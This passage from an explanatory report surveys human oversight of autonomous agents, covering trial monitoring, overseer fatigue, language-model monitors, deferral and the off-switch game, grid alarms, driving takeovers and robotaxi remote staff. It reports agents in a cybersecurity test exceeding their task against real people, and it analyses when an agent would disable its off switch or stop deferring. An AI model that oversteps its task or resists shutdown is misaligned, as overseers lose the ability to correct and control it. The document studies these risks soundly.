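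| Green | Needs a record so that later analysis can allow for it | When a fault happened and whom it affected |

Red and yellow faults triggered an automatic email to the engineers, but staff checked the number of prompts by hand because the team had little time to write software. The team also considered harms that the reward did not capture, such as the agent draining people's phone batteries.

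The team chose a fallback for each kind of failure in advance. Every morning the agent planned prompts for the next 70 days, so if the agent crashed, each phone could follow the last plan it had received. If the agent couldn't build a plan, the software chose each prompt by a virtual coin toss. If new data were faulty, the system stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

The trial used all three fallbacks. The log in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven faults, which affected 109 participant-days, about 2% of the trial. Two crashes accounted for 94 of those participant-days. In one smaller fault, the agent stopped receiving app data because the growing number of participants had pushed its requests over a limit.

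Clinic staff found one of the more serious problems when they noticed on their dashboard that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled. The agent was working properly, but another program hadn't waited long enough for the agent's plans and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Monitoring only the agent would have missed this. Because of another engineering fault, data from seven participants was saved incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave those participants out of their analysis.

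These checks covered the systems around the policy much better than the policy itself. During the trial, the agent appeared to learn that a morning prompt helped people who had brushed poorly, received many prompts and not opened the app the day before. The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times without that effect, and the same pattern appeared by chance. In some other situations, the learning seemed real. No alarm could have distinguished real learning from chance during the trial, because an agent that adapts to noise still sends a normal number of prompts, saves its data and updates on time.

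A second trial, MiWaves, shows that a fault's severity level depends on what the agent does. It used a similar agent to help 122 young adults cut down on cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the software didn't pass the change on to the agent, so some people received decisions meant for others. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) classed this as yellow, and engineers fixed it within a day. The same mix-up in an agent that doses vasopressors could kill a patient. A dosing agent would also need a different fallback. A coin toss is a sensible way to decide whether to send a prompt, but not whether to give a drug, so the agent would have to fall back on a standard protocol and a doctor.

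### The person watching

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds well to it, and watching a reliable agent prepares people poorly to do so. If one dose recommendation in 1,000 is harmful and a doctor sees 40 per shift, the doctor will see a harmful one about every 25 shifts. Almost every check finds nothing wrong, so the doctor's attention drifts, and the doctor gets little practice at choosing doses.

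The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". The more a system can do by itself, the less its operator practises the task and follows the current situation. Yet the operator has to step in when the system fails, which tends to be when the task is hardest. Later researchers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. It slows a person's response when they have to take over a vehicle.

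*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends the argument to language-model agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce long records faster than people can read them and keep asking for permission, until users approve requests without paying attention. If developers train later agents on those approvals, careless oversight may shape what the agents learn to do. The paper recommends pauses that make people think, rotation between tasks, training in recognising fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying skill.

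The mechanism is plausible, and decades of research on automation support it. There is less evidence specific to AI, and some of it comes from people writing essays or using chatbots. The paper doesn't measure how overseers of agents change over months. A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them treat some patients without the agent, but if the agent is better, those patients would lose some of the benefit so that others have a competent doctor when it fails.

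### Checking computer-use agents

Better displays might make the overseer's work easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once, using a step-by-step record and screenshots. Participants and the agent together got 16 of the 31 completed attempts wrong. One participant who ordered a pizza with two side dishes believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two.

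The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a summary of the process can hide the step that went wrong.

The researchers used these findings to build an interface that shows the requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants using it found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but the effect on accuracy was small (0.18) and not meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But the rise in misplaced confidence is a concern for oversight, because a confident overseer has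 less reason to check again.

### Alerts that follow a person's attention

Another approach directs the overseer's attention to what matters. Simple alarms for every critical event can overwhelm people, who then start to ignore them. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to decide which of 32 readings to highlight for someone watching four delivery drones. A model of human gaze predicted where the person would look next, and the system assumed that the person knew each reading's value from when they last looked at it.

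The alerting agent loses reward for each difference between a reading's true value and what the person believes it to be, and it loses more for more important readings. It also loses 500 points per step for each highlight. The penalty for an unnoticed rotor failure is 100 points per step, so, ignoring discounting, highlighting the failure for one step increases total reward only if it makes the person notice more than five steps sooner.

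In one simulated case, a drone met dangerous wind just as a failed rotor recovered. The agent highlighted the rotor, waited until the simulated person had looked at both readings, and then removed the highlight although the wind was still dangerous. This avoids a needless alarm if the person has understood the danger. But the agent counts a reading as understood once the person has looked at it, and people can look at a number without understanding it. The agent also sometimes failed to highlight critical events. Klößner and colleagues haven't yet tested it with real users. A hospital or drone company that adopted such a system would have a second agent whose reward somebody needs to check.

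### When tasks become too long to approve step by step

Having a person approve every action becomes impractical as agents take on longer tasks. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day, and a person who spent 15 seconds checking each one would need 12 hours. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions reduces the load, but the software then has to identify which actions are irreversible.

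An agent's ability to complete longer tasks doesn't show that people can safely leave it unattended. Researchers often measure progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that this success rate is too low for many uses, and that the measure reflects task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run unattended. They find that agents' ability to act on the world has grown more convincingly than people's ability to verify the results. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control.

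Developers therefore increasingly use one language model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action or alert a person. It can read everything without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. In the example above, suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would give a person about 31 actions a day to review instead of 2,880.

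The 90% is the weak point of this calculation because people rarely know the true figure. The agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitors that read this reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, but they consider such monitoring a valuable opportunity for safety. A monitor built from a similar model may also share the agent's blind spots.

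The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening in the advanced models the institute had tested. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected. During one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes, added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before resuming most of its work.

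People can check a monitor by reviewing a sample of the actions it let through, but this is slow when harm is rare. In the example, the monitor misses about 0.3 harmful actions a day among the roughly 2,850 actions it passes. Someone who reviewed 50 of those at random every day would find a harmful one about once in 200 days. Testers can plant harmful actions to learn much sooner how well the monitor catches them, but only for the kinds of harm they thought to plant.

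## Agents that hand decisions to a person

An agent defers when it hands a decision to a person. For example, a dosing agent might withhold a recommendation for an unusual patient and call the doctor. In an override, the person steps in, as when a doctor spots a doubtful dose and blocks it. Overrides depend on someone watching the agent, and people pay less attention when the agent is reliable. Deferral spares them much of the watching, but it requires the agent to recognise the cases it would get wrong. An agent that is confidently wrong won't defer, so a hospital that uses deferral still needs doctors who can override the agent.

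### When to hand over

*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisory layer for agents that manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The layer checks each action the agent proposes and decides whether a clinician should see it first.

One trigger is uncertainty. If several trained policies disagree too much about a patient, the decision goes to a clinician.

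Policies with the same gap in their training data can agree and still be wrong, so the layer also measures how much the patient differs from those in the training data. If the difference is large, it calls a clinician, however confident the agent is.

A risk threshold applies even when the patient is ordinary and the agent is confident. Singh and colleagues' examples include starting a drug at a high dose, treating someone with an acute problem, and going against a patient's documented wishes. People set these limits in advance, and the agent can't learn to bypass them. An agent that is 99% sure, with accurate confidence, will still be wrong in about ten of every 1,000 decisions. That error rate is tolerable for appointment reminders but not for high-dose prescriptions.

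The proposal also sends a case to a clinician, with raised priority, if the patient's blood pressure hasn't improved meaningfully after about eight weeks. This check can catch an agent that is confidently wrong because it relies on the patient's results rather than the agent's confidence, but only after about eight weeks of ineffective treatment.

The layer sends each action down one of three routes:

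| Route | If the clinician doesn't respond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | Nobody asked the clinician | Reminder to refill a prescription |
| Review with a default | The action goes ahead after a set time | Standard increase in medication |
| Clinician must decide | Nothing happens | Starting a new medication |

Review with a default leaves the clinician on the loop, even though it resembles asking for approval, because a proposal takes effect if nobody responds in time. If a clinic receives 40 proposals a day and staff fail to open 10% of them in time, four patients a day get a change in treatment that nobody has reviewed. That may be acceptable for changes that guidelines support, but the clinic shouldn't count those four changes as supervised.

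Singh and colleagues want decisions to move to routes that give the agent more freedom as it builds up a good record. That record would have to exclude proposals that nobody opened, or they would count as evidence that the agent is reliable. The simulations tested how the agent learns, but Singh and colleagues leave it to trials in real clinics to test whether the layer sends the right cases to clinicians.

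### The off-switch game

People impose these triggers on an agent from outside. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have its own incentive to let people stop it. An ordinary agent takes its reward function as given. If being switched off would reduce its reward and it can disable the switch, doing so can raise its return.

The game lasts one round. The agent can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The argument for waiting has four premises:

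1. The agent's goal is to maximise the value of the outcome to the person.
2. The agent is uncertain about that value, U, which could be positive or negative.
3. The person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative.
4. Waiting costs nothing.

By the third premise, an agent that waits gets U whenever U is positive and 0 otherwise. Acting at once gets the average of U, and switching off gets 0. Waiting can't be worse than either:

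$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

If the agent assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting for the person's decision is strictly better. The agent gets information about U from that decision without any penalty for waiting, and such information can't lower the expected value of a well-made choice.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a person who judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only in the good cases, so deferring is worth 6. If the person wrongly blocks 10% of the good cases and wrongly allows 10% of the bad ones, deferring is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.6. With an error rate of e, it is worth 6 − 14e, so the agent does better to switch itself off once the error rate exceeds about 43%.

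### A mistaken person and a certain agent

The agent in this example tolerates a lot of human error because it has little idea whether the action is good. The tolerance shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
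|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The doctors in the mock ward would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. With these payoffs, the agent that is 60% sure would expect 2.9 from deferring to them, so it has good reason to ask. The agent that is 90% sure would expect about 6 from deferring, less than the 7 it expects from acting alone.

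An agent is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that works out the person's preferences from those orders can do better than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that it would have chosen anyway.

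But the agent's confidence may be misplaced. The online essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes the general problem, known as fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no uncertainty left and no reason to defer to them. If it is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it will treat a request for chocolate as a mistake about their own tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that an agent could stop deferring earlier. If it can learn about U from another source, it may be better off disabling the switch, learning, and then deciding for itself.

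Designers can't fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait for a person's decision but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also relies on the convenient assumption that a fallible person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In one version of the example, the person would wrongly stop the +10 action 12% of the time but allow the −20 action only 2% of the time, which makes deferring worth 5.1. In medicine, the worst errors aren't always the easiest to see. A doctor may well notice an odd but harmless dose and miss a dangerous one that looks normal.

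*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) model human error more generally and still find that whether an agent defers to a fallible person depends on the agent's uncertainty. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even an uncertain agent might not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be sure that the person's choice will reveal their real preferences.

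### Errors in the agent's model

An agent can reason correctly from a wrong model of what people want. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about obeys less than it should. If a dosing agent's model omits a patient's refusal of aggressive treatment, the agent will interpret every order to stop on those grounds as a doctor's mistake. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, so designers who are unsure whether a feature matters should include it.

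Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage a single programming error can do. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent treat the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it values both possible outcomes above the safe action. The −50 outcome therefore occurs 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the best outcome is worth. Adding an off switch doesn't change this result if the agent is free to ignore it.

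If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey a stop command, the person can get an average of 0.9 points. Even this fails if the agent can avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, since nobody can verify an agent's whole model of human values. For an infusion pump, that could mean a stop button that blocks the agent's commands without relying on its software.

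### When the agent and the person know different things

Even a perfectly rational person can be the wrong one to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an agent that has found some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely:

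| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since running old code loses at most 1. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user makes no mistakes and wants the same thing as the agent.

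If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and get (3 + 5)/4 = 2. An agent that hands over a decision should therefore also share what it knows. A doctor who gets only an alarm and a proposed dose is like the user who can't see the code. However, partial information isn't always an improvement. Garber and colleagues prove that with a limited channel between the agent and the user, the best policy can defer less often than it would with no channel.

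### More than one round

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to many rounds. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other worth +1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. An agent that maximises the total would stay on and propose the other action in the next round. The essay proposes letting the person answer "wait" as well as "stop". A shutdown command then means the person really wants the agent off, so the agent no longer has a reason to ignore it.

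The burden of asking also grows over many rounds. A household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be safe but nearly useless, so a sensible agent will sometimes act without asking. The essay argues that when agents fail its strict test, they often do so harmlessly, by pausing or trying something cautious instead of carrying out the rejected action.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the original result as holding only when the agent's uncertainty is accurate, people's interventions are informative enough, and the agent has no better way to learn the same thing. Most of the agents in earlier sections don't meet even the first two premises of the off-switch game. The AI Clinician treats its points for survival as all that people want, and it doesn't model whether those points are right. It also can't disable anything, because its only actions are doses. Designers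 have to build deferral into such an agent separately. The off-switch argument matters more for agents that can change their own controls.

### Handing over in time

The simplest way to let an agent defer is to make deferral one of its actions. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for a single prescription. An agent that defers earns the reward of the doctor's actual prescription, plus an adjustment that controls how often it defers. The agent learned to decide for itself in the cases where doctors did worst and to leave the others to them. This is a better rule than deferring whenever the agent is uncertain, since the doctor may be even less reliable in those cases. The rule also limits the number of alerts.

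An agent that judges each decision separately can hand over too late in a course of treatment. Suppose an agent wants to keep a patient on pills, and the doctor would switch to injections. Another month of pills gives 2 points now and 5 from later care. The injection gives only 1 point now, because of side effects, but 9 from later care. An agent that compares only this month's results keeps the decision, although over the whole treatment that gives 7 points and handing over gives 10. By the time the pills are visibly failing, it may be too late to recover all of the difference.

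Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with waiting one more step, and allow for further deferrals later. Their agent defers when this condition holds:

$$P\left(V_{\text{agent now}} < V_{\text{doctor now}} - c\right) > \tau$$

Each V is the value of the whole remaining treatment, c is the penalty for calling the doctor, and τ is a threshold that people choose. The agent estimates the probability from many models of how patients respond, all consistent with the records. In the example, with a penalty of 1, deferring is worth 9 and waiting is worth 7. If 70% of the models agree that deferring is better, the agent calls the doctor at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Joshi and colleagues suggest a lower penalty in critical care than in chronic care, so that the agent defers more readily in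 critical care.

In tests on synthetic, partly synthetic and real data where patients' responses changed over time, the method gave a better balance between outcomes and the number of deferrals. However, it models the doctor as a policy estimated from old records. A real doctor who takes over partway through an agent's plan, after weeks of rarely treating such patients, may do worse than the records suggest. Hidden confounding can also bias this method as easily as it biases a dosing policy.

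### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it only has to make mistakes less often over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop this assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's score is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the probabilities for each round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round therefore has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

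Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided every one. Without further assumptions, no rule for choosing when to ask prevents this.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn from examples, in a precise mathematical sense, and that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for an agent that can ask the mentor for help. As the number of rounds grows, the agent asks about a shrinking share of situations, and its total extra risk compared with the mentor's falls toward zero. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it doesn't need to see any outcomes.

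In a hospital, the assumption about similar situations most needs checking, because two patients with almost the same readings can need opposite treatment if one has an allergy that isn't in the agent's state. The agent would then copy a safe answer into a case where it is dangerous, and nothing in its state would prompt it to ask. The guarantee also depends on the mentor, so a mentor who makes fatal mistakes passes them on to the agent.

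### Alarms on a power grid

A competition in 2021 tested whether agents could warn people before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition, in which about 100 participants entered agents to run a simulated power grid. Each agent faced 24 week-long scenarios and could reroute power or change production every five minutes. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a line. Other lines could then overload and disconnect, until part of the grid lost power and the scenario ended.

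Besides running the grid, the agent could raise an alarm and say in which of three areas it expected trouble. Each alarm drew on a budget that represented the operator's attention. The budget held at most three alarms and recovered by 1.5 a day, so an agent that had used it up had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. An agent received the full 100 alarm points for a scenario without a blackout. For a blackout with a valid alarm, it received up to 100 points depending on the timing, and lost a third of them if the alarm named the wrong area. It lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm. An agent that survived 16 scenarios and gave no warning before the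 blackouts in the other eight would average zero. Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. Most of the missed warnings came ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line, and one came 75 minutes before.

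The agents were worse at locating the trouble than at timing their alarms. Only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, assuming the scores used a penalty based on the square of the timing error. The published scores fit that penalty, not the proportional one in the paper's formula. Marot and colleagues also note that some of the good timing was luck, because the agents had no budget left for further alarms they probably would have sent.

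The winner planned up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. It sent 0.63 alarms a day, compared with 0.78 for the runner-up, and lacked the budget for an alarm only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10%. Even so, it must have sent roughly 80 alarms over the whole test to warn of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms probably marked real dangers that the agent then dealt with, but an operator would have had to investigate all of them.

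Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one power line was down and another was overloaded. It gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for an agent that chose its actions well. When they added a simulation of what would happen if another line failed, the figures rose to 21 and 13. A capable agent fixes the obvious problems, so its remaining failures are harder to foresee. To warn of them, it has to predict the limits of its own ability as well as the state of the grid.

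The competition measured the agents' warnings, but no operators took part and an alarm had no effect on the grid. Nobody therefore knows how many of the nine blackouts a person could have prevented with 15 to 45 minutes' notice. Marot and colleagues conclude that the agents aren't yet trustworthy enough.

### Assistants that leave the choice to the operator

An agent can also leave every important decision to a person and only suggest what to do. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) turned an agent built to run a grid by itself into an assistant of this kind. Software watches the grid and starts the agent when a line is about to overload. The agent searches for actions that would help and gives the operator a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator tries them in a simulator, and an action is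 applied to the real grid only after the operator confirms it. Operators have between a few minutes and several hours to act, so they can spend most of that time checking the suggestions.

The ranking depends on forecasts, which can be wrong. Fuxjäger and colleagues planned actions for one forecast and then changed the wind power, for example by raising it 25% in the east and lowering it 25% in the west. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced overloads compared with doing nothing, but a small share made the overloads much worse, with potentially disastrous results. An operator who tests a suggestion only against the original forecast will miss these cases, so the simulator should also show how each action performs if the wind changes.

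The operator also chooses from a list the agent drew up and, as in the drone experiment, may rarely reject every option. Operators who know the network well are more likely to think of something better, but they may lose that knowledge by relying on the list. In an earlier design study, *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) name over-reliance and loss of skill as two of the most damaging risks for control rooms. They want operators to keep solving some problems by hand, so that they still know how to run the grid when the assistant has no good suggestion and hands the decision to them.

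## Taking over from an agent in driving, rail and air traffic

A takeover happens when a person takes back control from an agent that is already acting. Power-grid operators may have minutes or hours to study a suggestion, but a driver on a motorway may have only seconds, so even one who knows exactly what to do can be too late.

### Five steps before the deadline

The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the action needs time to work. The takeover prevents the harm only if:

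$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{work}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here t_harm is the time until the harm if nobody acts, and t_work is how long before the harm the action must start to prevent it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the driver takes five seconds to start braking after a warning. The car covers 150 metres in that time. Hard braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres. The warning therefore has to come more than 225 metres before the obstacle, or 7.5 seconds at the original speed.

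The car can make the driver's task easier by slowing down before the driver takes over. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the warning, it will be travelling at 20 m/s at the takeover, and the total distance falls to about 158 metres.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. The review measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Takeover time doesn't show whether that input was good or came in time.

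The largest collection of such measurements is a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, presumably because they had more to understand.

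Manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars give a much lower average reaction time of 1.14 seconds. The drivers were test drivers paid to watch the road, which probably explains much of the difference, so the average is a poor guide to how fast an ordinary owner would react while reading.

Average takeover times are a poor guide because a few people take far longer than the rest. Older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long upper tail, about one in 100 would need more than ten seconds. That is the minimum time the UN rule for lane-keeping on motorways normally gives drivers to take over. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their own meta-analysis studied means, even though collisions come from the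 outliers.

They also caution that it measured how long people took to respond, not how well they drove afterwards. Liang and colleagues report that drivers who get very little time respond quickly but tend to overreact, while drivers who get more time respond later and handle the car more steadily. A hospital or car maker that trained people only to respond faster could therefore make takeovers worse.

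### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had a safety driver whose job was to take over. The timings here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was approaching at 45 mph, about 20 metres per second. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The driver, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

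At that speed, hard braking at 6 m/s² takes about 34 metres, so the car had to start braking about 1.7 seconds before it would have reached the pedestrian. That left nearly four seconds after the sensors detected her to notice, understand, decide and act. A person might have seen her later than the sensors did because it was night, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. With one second left, even an instant reaction could not have stopped the car in time.

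Uber relied on that driver alone to handle emergencies, so its software did not brake hard to reduce the impact when it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available again while its own software was driving.

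### What remote staff can do

Driverless services have no one at the wheel, so they employ people in control centres to help vehicles that get stuck or are unsure. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. In the reply for the trucking company Aurora, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, explains that staff only give information or advice, and that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Other companies' replies, which the senator published together with Interiano's, describe somewhat different powers:

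| Company | Help that staff can give | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph; never used outside training |
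| Tesla | Give advice or change the car's path | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |

None of these arrangements lets a person prevent an imminent collision. Waymo's staff respond to requests for help from its cars instead of watching particular ones. An available person replies within seconds on average, and the car can reject the advice. Most of the time, the car resolves the problem before anyone replies.

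According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one person for every 43 vehicles, although some vehicles will have been parked. The same figures give about 34 passenger trips per hour that each person is on duty. The official ratio is confidential, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Without knowing how often they do, nobody outside the companies can work out how close the staff are to being overloaded.

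Senator Markey's report discusses latency, the delay in sending a signal, at length. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff in the Philippines. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so that delay would matter a great deal to someone steering it remotely, but much less to someone responding to a request from a stationary car. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists national security and privacy among Markey's other concerns.

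### A wrong answer in Austin

In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt.

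A lack of time didn't cause the mistake, because the car was stationary and could have waited. It would have been safer with no human help. The worker was in Michigan, so the longer delay to overseas centres doesn't explain the mistake either.

The case also weakens the companies' assurance that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected. But it requests help with a possible school bus because it can't identify the bus itself, so it is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer. Asking a second person before passing a possible school bus would take a few seconds and would catch many such errors, provided the two people don't see the same misleading picture.

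The software seems mostly responsible for Waymo vehicles passing school buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct a fault that could make them pass a bus after slowing or stopping. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) cites 19 violations reported by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta, along with Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

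### A queue in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in already crowded streets.

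A small increase in demand can cause long delays. Suppose 70 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 160, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of almost nine minutes. Staffing for an average day works only if cars need help independently of each other, which isn't the case when a power cut affects them all at once.

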